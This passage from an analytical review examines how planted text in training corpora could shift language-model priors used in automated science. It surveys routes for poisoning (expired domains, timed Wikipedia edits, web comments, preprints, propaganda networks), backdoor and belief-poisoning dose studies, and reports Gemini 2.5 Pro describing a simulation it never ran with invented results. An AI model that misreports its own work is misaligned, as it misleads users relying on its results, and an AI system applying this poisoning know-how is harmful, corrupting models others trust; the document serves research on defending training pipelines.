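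The explicit calculation preserves a tampered prior just as it preserves a clean one. Suppose planted text had pushed the same model's prior down from 0.96 to 0.04, and the balanced facts still produced a direct answer of 0.51. A program that asked directly would then report the same probability for the clean and poisoned models, while the explicit update would report 0.74 for the clean model and 0.27 for the poisoned one. GPT-4o's failure to use its prior would have removed the effect of the tampering, along with the effect of everything else the model had learned about health and lifespan.

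Priors may be most vulnerable to poisoning on obscure questions, where planted documents can give the model a view it previously lacked. Since the February update, the model can decline to comment, and a prior based on few answers shifts easily with new evidence. If only 5 of 30 answers express a view, all of them "uncertain", and the model answers "definitely true" 30 times after the test, the posterior is 0.91. If planted documents had made all 30 initial answers "definitely false", the same test would give a posterior of 0.5.

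Planted text could also steer the search away from a true result by making it unsurprising, even if every planted document is correct. Suppose the model initially answers "true" 10 times out of 30, and all 30 answers are "true" after a successful test. The belief rises from 0.34 to 0.66, and the search moves towards related hypotheses. If planted documents had raised the first count to 28, the belief would rise only from 0.91 to 0.95. The original program would give this result no reward, and the updated one would give it only a small reward.

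### Whether the answers follow the rules of probability

Asking a model for a probability avoids the penalty for long sentences, but the wording of the question can still change the answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, and a broader event should never get a lower probability than a narrower one it contains. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers broke these rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in three of 30 scenarios and its smaller Gemma 4 31B in one.

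Priors collected by separate questions may therefore not form a probability distribution. AutoDiscovery handles hypotheses one at a time, so it does not need their priors to sum to one. This would be a bigger problem for a program that asked about rival theories separately and compared the answers. If rephrasing the question moves the log odds by a nat or two, a shift of the same size caused by poisoning would be hard to notice.

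Filbry and colleagues then tested how well models update on evidence. They invented worlds of fictional proteins, so that training text could not help, and told the model the exact probabilities that governed each measurement. The model received a prior and some results and had to return the posterior, which the researchers could calculate. In one example with even prior odds, the correct posterior after a measurement was 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma 4 31B, answering immediately, gave 0.643 and 0.357. Its log odds for the right protein were 0.6 nats, when they should have been 3.4. When it could write out its reasoning first, it got the exact answer.

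In a harder version, the posterior had no formula and required simulation. Without a code tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes described a simulation it had not run and reported invented results. In one case it gave a posterior of 0.847 for a protein whose true posterior was about 0.26, but with a code tool it gave 0.266. Filbry and colleagues conclude that recent models with reasoning and tools may no longer need an outside program to do their updating.

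These results are compatible with the AutoDiscovery test, which used an older model and a prior that was never written in the prompt. In the protein worlds, the experimenters supplied the prior, so the study measures how models use a prior, not how good the models' own priors are. Filbry and colleagues remark that in practice a prior could come from the existing literature. In that case, planted papers could affect it without entering any training corpus. Better updating would also remove the accidental protection in the AutoDiscovery test, because a model that follows Bayes's rule accurately gives a tampered prior its full weight.

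### A prior set by description length

Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would base its prior on description length instead of asking a language model for it. A theory described in L bits would get a prior proportional to 2^−L, so a theory that needs 120 bits would be about a million times less probable than one that needs 100, a difference of 13.9 nats in log probability.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal further. Its hypotheses are causal models, programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on others. The prior favours short descriptions but gives every causal model some probability above zero, so enough data could make any of them probable. Conditioning this prior on a fixed dataset gives a posterior over all the statements the system can express.

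Nobody could calculate that posterior exactly, so they would train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate it. Given a question and a context, the Predictor estimates the posterior probability that the answer is yes. It can answer directly or with the help of a second learned component, the Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements. To judge a mathematical conjecture, for example, the Explainer might suggest a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate how probable the sketch is and how probable the conjecture is if the sketch is right. The system would then average over several suggestions. The paper gives requirements for these components and arguments about them, but does not present a finished system.

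If the designers measured L in a fixed programming language, no corpus could change the prior, just as none can change Desmond's count of nodes and symbols. A corpus could change the prior if they measured L with a language model's code, which gives shorter codewords to more familiar text. Suppose a mechanism takes 40 bits to spell out, and planted papers make its name familiar enough to take only 20. Every theory that uses the mechanism once would gain 13.9 nats in log prior, even if no paper argued that the theory was true.

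Poisoning could also act through the Explainer, because it is a learned model that proposes statements. An explanation it rarely suggests would seldom enter the average. Yuh and colleagues' method has the same weakness when a family is missing from its pool. However, whenever the dataset records that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, so a planted claim would always be considered, though it might get no weight.

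Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, but they suggest that experiments with one that does could provide evidence that the design is safer and reasons more accurately. Such a Predictor would begin with whatever preferences it had acquired in pretraining. In theory, training it towards the posterior would remove them, but nobody has measured how completely.

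In the full design, the system would record most texts as claims that somebody made, so planted documents would enter as data and affect the posterior through the likelihood. Bengio and colleagues think it would be difficult to steer the posterior towards a particular outcome by choosing data, but their analysis excludes deliberate attempts to do so, as well as priors that someone has engineered.

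## How planted text reaches a training corpus

Planted text can shift a prior in any of these ways only if it is in the corpus when a developer trains the model. Anyone can post text on the open web, but they do not choose which pages a developer collects or keeps.

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, and that most training corpora contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. The archive probably holds over 100 trillion tokens, so developers leave most of it out. Their filters remove duplicate pages, leftover computer code, pornography and hate speech. The crawler skips pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media.

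### Expired domains and timed edits

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on how poisoned data affects a model, taking for granted that an attacker could get the data into a real training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. If the owner of a listed address lets the domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and change what later users receive. In 2022, lapsed domains hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each of ten such datasets. Buying enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 750 million images, would have cost no more than $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and counted the requests without serving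 any content. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Buying domains works better for planting pictures than scientific claims. A buyer could replace an image but not its caption, which was fixed in the published list. A corpus made from Common Crawl's archive is also less exposed, because every developer works from the same saved copy.

Wikipedia is a more direct way to plant text. It publishes a complete copy of its English articles twice a month, and developers train on these copies because the site forbids them to crawl the live pages. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy keeps whatever was on each page when the copying program reached it. The program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land shortly before the page is copied. From 18 months of edit history, Carlini and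 colleagues estimated that an attacker could plant text in 6.5% of English articles this way. Their estimates for the other language editions they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

They made no edits, and they doubt that anyone could reach such rates in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. They also recommend delaying the release of each copy. Editors on the English Wikipedia undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a day's delay would keep most of them out of the released copy.

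Researchers looking for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack found one suspicious domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. Six of the ten datasets now come with digital fingerprints that reveal a changed image, but the fingerprints also flag harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

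Wikipedia's share of training text has fallen. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, an open collection from 2020. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo 3 models. But a Wikipedia article on an obscure scientific question may be one of very few documents in the corpus on that question, so Wikipedia's overall share is a poor guide to its influence there.

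### From a comment box to a training set

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues studied the rest of the web, where many pages have comment sections that let readers add text. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that a page has comments, that a planted comment appears in the plain text extracted from the page, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

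They sampled 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on saved copies, replacing existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering programs used for Dolma 3. The table shows their figures scaled to 100,000 pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
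|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes simple rules, such as those on length and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language check | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages with planted comments that reach them, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13%. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, 7.2% of the time, so most of the loss has little to do with the planted text. The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mainly on the page around it. They also do not check facts. In one test, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter.

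Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that shows comments, and all those pages would have to be open to strangers. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts without an account. If only those pages counted and the other rates stayed the same, the inclusion rate would be about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share.

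An attacker would need about 190,000 attempts at the higher rate, or about 820,000 at the lower, to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number Souly and colleagues used for their backdoors. Both figures fall within the range of 100,000 to a million that Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Planting a belief may take a different number of documents. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted comments, which shifted the models' preferences, though instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger of these models.

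Advertisements did not prove to be a workable route for planted text, although an attacker can pay to place them on thousands of sites. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements, and 92.9% of the slots were empty containers that a browser fills only when someone opens the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared inside separate frames that the page's own text does not include, and the little text that remained came from the advertising networks, not from advertisers.

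### What rewriting leaves in place

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, so a planted document has to survive paraphrasing as well as filtering. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Planted text survived more often when it worked through its meaning than when it relied on exact characters. Strings of random characters, which earlier researchers had used to make a model produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents. Harmful answers meant to weaken a model's safety training survived in 70%, but the trigger phrase intended to set them off survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company or product is better than a rival survived in 65.3%.

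A planted hypothesis belongs with the last group because it is a claim in ordinary language and needs no trigger. Rewriting would remove most backdoors but leave about two-thirds of such claims. It might even raise the scores of some claims when a program scores hypotheses by text probability, because paraphrasing each copy of a planted sentence separately would spread the claim over many wordings.

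This is an inference from claims about Boeing and Pfizer, which are short and easy to paraphrase. Nobody seems to have tested a hypothesis that depends on an equation or a precise condition, which a rewriting model might garble or correct.

### Papers as a way in

Scientific papers can bypass much of this because developers use curated collections of scholarly text as well as web pages. The Pile, for example, includes papers from arXiv, where scientists post preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. A developer who includes a whole archive also includes its bad papers, so HALFLIFE's 5.5% does not apply to them.

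Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large preprint repositories and found that scientists who use language models produce manuscripts faster, and that traditional signals of quality, such as complex language, are becoming unreliable. A filter that looks for scholarly prose would be less reliable for the same reason, and it would also pass much of the output of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers to researchers who need publications. These customers probably do not care how their papers affect language models, but a fabricated result still adds weight to whichever hypothesis it supports.

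Some false text enters the record unintentionally. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced two invented people, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, through hundreds of independently produced AI-generated documents, including academic papers. The pair appear as volcano experts, astronauts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors. Language models tend to produce the two names together when asked for fictional experts, and training on these documents would expose models to the pair more often.

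### An invented disease

The clearest case of deliberate planting in science was a 2024 experiment led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg. Her team made up a condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that the team posted two fake studies to a preprint server to see whether language models would treat the condition as real. The studies were obviously fake, and Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* lists their invented funders as the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad.

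ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the claims as fact, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the hoax also fooled three researchers in India, who cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that retracted their paper after the hoax came out.

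A chatbot can pick up a false claim from its training corpus, in which case the claim is part of whatever prior the model supplies. It can also find the preprints by searching the web while answering, in which case the model itself is unchanged and would not repeat the claim with search switched off. The answers about bixonimania do not show which happened. Researchers could find out by switching search off and comparing model versions whose training data ended before and after the preprints appeared.

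Bixonimania was also an easy target for either route because nobody had written about it before, so the fake studies were the entire literature. A planted hypothesis would usually face competing hypotheses that already have papers about them.

### The Pravda network

The evidence that political propaganda has entered models through planted text is disputed. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material across Europe. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites later investigations that counted over 3.6 million articles from this "Pravda network" in 2024. Because few people read the sites, the investigators concluded that the network's main purpose was apparently to fill training data. The researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" were more careful about motive. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming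 to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), they wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot flagged it as disinformation.

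Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025, putting 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a claim. The citations came almost entirely from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, such as particular laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers conclude that the cause was "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else is available.

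The narrow pattern is weaker evidence against planting than Alyukov and colleagues suggest. They reason that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of prompt. But someone who wanted to change a model's answers with little effort would choose topics that others had neglected. They also acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. Obscure scientific hypotheses are neglected much as those laboratories are.

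Neither test provides much evidence about training. All four chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, and a link in an answer normally comes from a search. NewsGuard itself, as quoted by the Russian news site Meduza (2025), accused the network of infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". However, Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini must have got those claims from somewhere else, which could have been other websites or its training corpus.

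Planted text can still reach a corpus indirectly, through pages that cite it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite the network's sites. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual European model, removed these sites from its corpus, along with other domains under EU sanctions. Removing the sites would not by itself remove Wikipedia sentences that relied on them.

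### One-sided text that nobody planted

The strongest evidence that interested parties have shaped models through training comes from ordinary state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for text matching media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found matches in 3.1 million, or 1.64%, of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%.

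Commercial models had evidently also seen such text. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, they completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web. Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when the prompt was in Chinese. State media was far more concentrated in this training data than it would be in a real corpus, so the experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed those of commercial models.

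Chinese state media write mainly for Chinese readers, and most of this material predates interest in training data. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that state efforts to shape public discussion can affect models "sometimes unintentionally". Training programs process such text the same way as text written to influence a model. The literature of a scientific field can be just as lopsided, because journals prefer positive results or because one industry pays for most of the studies.

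A review of the weedkiller glyphosate, sold as Roundup, shows how widely a paper can spread when a company with a stake in its conclusions helps write it. Three scientists published the review under their own names in 2000, concluding that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Emails released through a lawsuit in 2017 showed that employees of Monsanto, Roundup's manufacturer, had written much of it. The journal retracted it only in November 2025, after other papers had cited it 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

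Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who requested the retraction, traced the review into government documents and Wikipedia. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), they report that several Wikipedia editors tried to note that the review was ghostwritten, but higher-level editors kept removing the notes. Wikipedia's editors defended keeping it as a source by saying that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it. Kaurov and Oreskes argue that the review now reaches people through AI models, which train on Wikipedia and academic papers. This is plausible, but they did not test any model. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because a model could have learned the claim that glyphosate is safe from many other papers.

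The review's conclusion may still be right. The editor objected to the hidden authorship and to the review's reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies when others were available, but he did not show that the conclusion was false. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says that the acknowledgements properly credited the company's staff and that regulators worldwide have independently judged glyphosate not to be carcinogenic. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classes it as probably carcinogenic. Oliver Jones, a chemist quoted in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, argues that doubtful authorship does not make the results wrong and that regulators weigh many studies. Even if the conclusion is right, a model's prior may give it too much weight, because the model may have learned one company's view as the judgement of three independent scientists,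 and learned it again from papers that cited them.

Honest mistakes persist in the same way. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes an example in which Olmo 3 7B Instruct, one of the models trained on Dolma 3, answers confidently without accounting for a later correction or retraction. One example does not show how common this is. A journal's retraction notice does not change the papers that have already repeated the claim, and those papers stay in the archives developers use to build the next corpus.

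## How many planted documents shift a model

The effect of planted text depends on the amount, which researchers give either as a share of the corpus or as a number of documents. Zhang and colleagues, for example, let their attacker write one token in a thousand. Within a single corpus, either figure can be converted into the other, but the two lead to very different predictions as corpora grow. If an attack needs 0.001% of the text, the attacker must plant 1 million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion and 200 million in a corpus of 20 trillion. If it needs a fixed number of documents, the attacker needs no more for the larger corpus. Getting them in may even be easier, because a larger corpus includes more of the web.

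Experiments suggest that installing a backdoor takes a fixed number of planted documents. There is less evidence on shifting a model's beliefs, but it suggests that the number needed depends on how much other text the corpus contains about the same question.

### The 250-document backdoor

Souly and colleagues ran the largest experiment, training 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers trained three models for each combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents.

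Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the resulting gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

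The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor was no weaker in the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times smaller.

Souly and colleagues checked the pattern on other behaviours. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on. They also poisoned fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack worked more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

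They then fitted formulas to these results by symbolic regression. According to the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. They warn that many other formulas would fit nearly as well, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operators could produce a different one.

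The required number varies with training settings, however. On GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) sixteenfold raised it from 20 to 90. Packing many poisoned samples into the same training step also made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour. Developers shuffle their corpora, so an outsider's documents would normally be spread thinly across training steps anyway.

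Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them. Training aimed directly at the behaviour worked much faster. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. This required knowing what the backdoor did, so a developer unaware of a planted belief would not know which corrective examples to write.

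None of this work tested belief in a theory. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours that appear after a trigger, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Beliefs probably differ from these behaviours. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so clean text doesn't teach the model to follow it with anything else. Other people do write about scientific questions, though, and a larger corpus will usually contain more of their writing.

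### Citroen or Renault

The first belief-poisoning experiments could not show whether shifting a model takes a fixed number of planted documents or a fixed share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained every size of model on the same 100 billion tokens and tested beliefs at only one dose, 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. They tried lower doses only for the gibberish backdoor, which clearly survived instruction tuning at 0.001%. If they divided the 100 million tokens evenly among their 100 comparisons, each comparison got about a million, so the corpus must have repeated each of the 40 short exchanges written for it hundreds of times.

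They considered 0.1% within an outsider's reach because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they copied, and an attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.27% of that corpus. In Dolma 3, where Wikipedia's share is far smaller, the same edits would reach only about 0.004% of documents. Lower doses are therefore more realistic, at least for attacks through Wikipedia.

Graf and colleagues trained models on text in which 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens were planted. The models came in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each planted example was a question followed by an answer that gave a reason, such as comfort, safety or cost.

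To test a model, they compared the probability it assigned to an answer favouring the planted company with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the company names swapped. They used 20 questions for each pair of companies, none of which were in the training data. This is the closest published measurement to a prior over two hypotheses. Longer statements tend to get lower probabilities, but the comparison mostly avoids this problem because the two answers contain the same words in a different order.

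The models trained without planted text scored between 51% and 57%, where 50% means no preference. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, planted text at 0.001% raised the score by 11.2 points, from 52.5% to 63.7%. After instruction tuning, the rise was only 2.3 points.

Graf and colleagues do not report how many tokens they planted, but the numbers can be calculated from the design. Their 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 26,000 tokens. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the same share is 520,000 tokens. The table applies this arithmetic to all fifteen of their poisoned models that used chat-formatted text, sorted by number of planted tokens. The rises are in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

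| Planted tokens | Model size (parameters) | Share of training tokens | Rise in base model | Rise after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
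| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.84 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 |
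| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the base models (before instruction tuning), the rise closely follows the number of planted tokens, increasing almost without a break until it levels off near 20 points at around 3 million tokens. The planted tokens' share of the corpus is a worse predictor. At a share of 0.001%, the rise ranges from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

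The clearest comparisons are between models trained on similar numbers of planted tokens at different shares. The 65-million model with 260,000 planted tokens rose by 9.5 points. The 709-million model with 284,000 rose by 11.1, although it was trained on about eleven times as much clean text. Near 2.7 million planted tokens, the same two models rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. In one pair that fits less well, the 1.3-billion model with 520,000 planted tokens rose by 11.2 points and the 150-million model with 600,000 rose by 16.0, so the share may still matter somewhat.

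Ranking all fifteen models gives a similar answer. The rank correlation between the rises and the token counts is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the correlation between the rises and the shares is 0.89. The gap is not large because the two measures of dose mostly increase together, and the matched pairs are better evidence than the correlations.

### What a rise of 11 points is worth

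The 520,000 tokens planted in the 1.3-billion model are close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but in much smaller pieces. Planted comments like those Graf and colleagues tested for survival hold roughly 50 tokens each, so it would take about 10,000 of them to supply 520,000 tokens. At Graf and colleagues' estimated inclusion rate, someone would have to attempt about 8 million comments. Papers are longer, and about 300 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used would supply as many tokens. Nobody appears to have tested whether 300 long documents move a preference as far as 10,000 short ones.

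It is unclear how to convert the rise into nats, because Graf and colleagues describe the score in one table as how often the model prefers the planted company and in another as a probability. If it is an average probability, the rise from 52.5% to 63.7% is a shift of about 0.46 nats, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. The 2.3 points left after instruction tuning would be about 0.09 nats, and even the largest rise in the table would be only about 0.9 nats. If the score is how often the model prefers the planted company, it can't be converted, because the model can prefer that company by a hundredth of a nat or by ten.

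Under the probability reading, the planted text would matter only when competing hypotheses are nearly tied. Several gaps between leading equations in Bartlett and colleagues' cosmology test were smaller than 0.9 nats. By contrast, ten days of counting particles produced a log Bayes factor of 9.2 nats.

A planted paper would probably shift a base model less than the planted text did in this experiment. Graf and colleagues tested each base model with questions in the same format as its planted text, but a scientist's prompt would rarely match a planted paper's wording so closely. The clean models also had only a slight preference between the companies, so the planted text had little to overcome. A model would start with a much stronger preference for an established theory over a fringe one.

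### What instruction tuning removes

After instruction tuning, shown in the last column of the table, the rise no longer follows the number of planted tokens. It depends more on the size of the model, and in the two largest it never exceeds 3.3 points. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its rise and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14%.

Planted text without chat markers had even less effect after instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues also planted their examples with "Q:" and "A:" labels, and with no labels. At the 0.1% dose, these two formats and the chat format all moved the base models by 17 to 21 points. After instruction tuning, the unlabelled version had no effect, moving the 709-million-parameter model by 0.1 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by −0.3. A planted scientific paper would look more like the unlabelled text than like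 a chat.

Zhang and colleagues' poisoned models, by contrast, still leaned towards the planted side after instruction tuning, up to the largest size of 7 billion parameters. They also put their models through a second round of training on human preferences, which Graf and colleagues did not. A larger dose cannot explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues planted about a million tokens per comparison, if they split the total evenly, while Graf and colleagues planted up to 52 million for a single one. No experiment has isolated the cause, but the two groups used different tuning data and corpora, and Zhang and colleagues planted their exchanges in five chat formats.

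How much tuning protects a scientific prior from planted documents depends on the program that uses the model. AutoDiscovery asks a tuned assistant whether a hypothesis is true, so its priors would reflect whatever effect of the documents remains after tuning. A program that scores sentences by their text probability could just as well use a base model, which keeps the full effect. Researchers might choose a base model because its probabilities seem closer to the corpus, but their priors would then be more exposed to poisoning.

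Both sets of models are also far smaller than those behind current chatbots. If the decline that Graf and colleagues saw between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters continued, the effect in a large assistant would be negligible. Zhang and colleagues' result at 7 billion parameters suggests that the decline may not continue.

### True and false statements about the same facts

Experiments with company names cannot show how much opposing text matters, because ordinary web pages probably contain few direct comparisons of Citroen's comfort with Renault's. *Layer of Truth* is more useful here. The researchers continued pretraining open models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on a corpus made only of statements about the facts under test, such as which animal runs fastest. For each fact, they wrote true and false statements in the style of news reports, encyclopedias, forum posts and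 academic prose.

The paper's "poison ratio" is the share of these statements that are false, so a ratio of 10% means one false statement for every nine true ones about the same facts. The ratio is not the share of a web corpus that the attacker wrote, so it cannot be compared with Zhang and colleagues' 0.1%.

At a ratio of 10%, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% and 100% more than 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which its own results do not support.)

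At every ratio of true to false statements, between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither the true nor the false option. Among the remaining answers, about a tenth were false when a tenth of the statements were false, and a little under half were false when half of the statements were. These shares are close to those of an idealised model that reproduces the frequencies in its corpus. The match is not exact, since models given only false statements still produced some true answers, presumably because of their original pretraining.

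These results alone do not separate the effect of the share of false statements from the effect of their number, because every run had about the same length and a higher ratio also meant more false statements. But the paper gives enough detail for a rough comparison. Each training step used four statements. With only false statements in the corpus, preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps, or 4,000 false statements, about 77 for each of the 52 facts. At a ratio of 10%, the full run of 12,000 steps contained about 4,800 false statements, or 92 per fact, and the false answer remained rare. So about the same number of false statements had a visible effect alone but little effect when mixed with nine times as many true ones.

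The comparison is loose because "visible shift" has no numerical definition and the learning rate changed during training. The paper also equates 1,000 steps with about 100,000 tokens, although its settings allow up to 1,024 tokens per step, or about ten times that total. Counting statements instead of tokens avoids this discrepancy. The comparison is still the best published hint that opposing text on the same question raises the number of planted statements needed to shift a model.

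The models' preferences also stayed level over long stretches of training and then flipped within a short interval. If beliefs generally change this way, a dose that appears harmless could be just below a harmful one, and an average over many facts would hide the threshold.

### Two thousand articles or forty thousand

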